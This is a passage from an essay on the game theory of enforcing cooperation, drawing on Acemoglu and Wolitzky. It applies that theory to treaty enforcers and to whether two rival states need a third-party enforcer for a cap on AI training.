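Even if the last enforcer has no superior, the people who depend on it can withdraw something it values. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) compares community enforcement, where everyone stops cooperating after someone cheats, with specialised enforcement, where an enforcer punishes the cheat even though doing so leaves it somewhat worse off.

The enforcer in their model benefits from cooperation, which may, for instance, fund its salary. If it fails to punish a cheat, everyone stops cooperating and it loses those benefits. Fear of the community's response therefore keeps the enforcer punishing cheats, which in turn deters ordinary people from cheating. In a hierarchy, higher officials can discipline lower ones, so only those at the top need to fear the community.

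When the enforcer's punishments are effective enough, the best arrangement is for it to punish a cheat once, as harshly as it can, after which everyone returns to cooperating. If the community also punishes the cheat by suspending cooperation, the enforcer will spend less on punishment, because it punishes only to preserve future cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per period to the enforcer and its discount factor, δ, is 0.9. It will spend up to 9 on a punishment if cooperation resumes right away, but at most 5.3 if the community stops cooperating for five periods after every violation.

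When the enforcer's punishments are weak, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the community should add its own, for example by excluding cheaters from the benefits of cooperation. They cite the medieval Maghribi traders, who kept distant agents honest without relying on a state. Community punishments work best in small groups where everyone knows how everyone else has behaved.

Community enforcement can also start a feud by accident. If a member has a 2% chance of breaking the rules by mistake, the chance of starting a feud is also 2%. With an enforcer that makes mistakes in 2% of cases, cooperation collapses only if both the member and the enforcer err, a 0.04% chance.

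Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat an enforcer that steals as similar to one that punishes too little, because the community can respond to both by withdrawing cooperation. This is reasonable for a police force that lives on taxes, but much less so for an agency that could take what it wanted without anyone's cooperation. A treaty enforcer should therefore depend on the treaty's members for money, staff and equipment for as long as it has power over them. No single member should supply enough of these to control or paralyse the enforcer.

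### When rivals need no third party

Two states can sometimes enforce an agreement by retaliating against each other. Suppose each receives a payoff of 2 per period while both keep to the cap and 1 while both race. If one state cheats, it receives 4 per period and the other receives 0, until the other starts racing too. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, permanent compliance is worth 20 to each state.

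| Periods of cheating before the victim responds | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 20.3 |

Retaliation deters cheating if the victim responds within three periods, but not if it takes four. The threat is believable because racing gives the victim a payoff of 1 per period instead of nothing. Northland and Southland would still need inspectors or instruments to detect cheating in time, but those verifiers would not need the power to punish. The agency with the off switch would not deter much more cheating, and it would add danger.

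This only works if the victim can still hurt the cheater after discovering the violation. If cheating brought Northland a permanent victory, it would receive 4 in every period, for a total of 40, and Southland, like Fearon's gunslinger who has been shot in the back, could not retaliate. So whether a cap on AI training needs an enforcer depends on how much of a lead a hidden training run would give and whether Southland could catch up. If Southland could catch up, the two states should spend their money on early detection. Otherwise, they need either a mechanism that prevents the run or an enforcer willing to act before it finishes.
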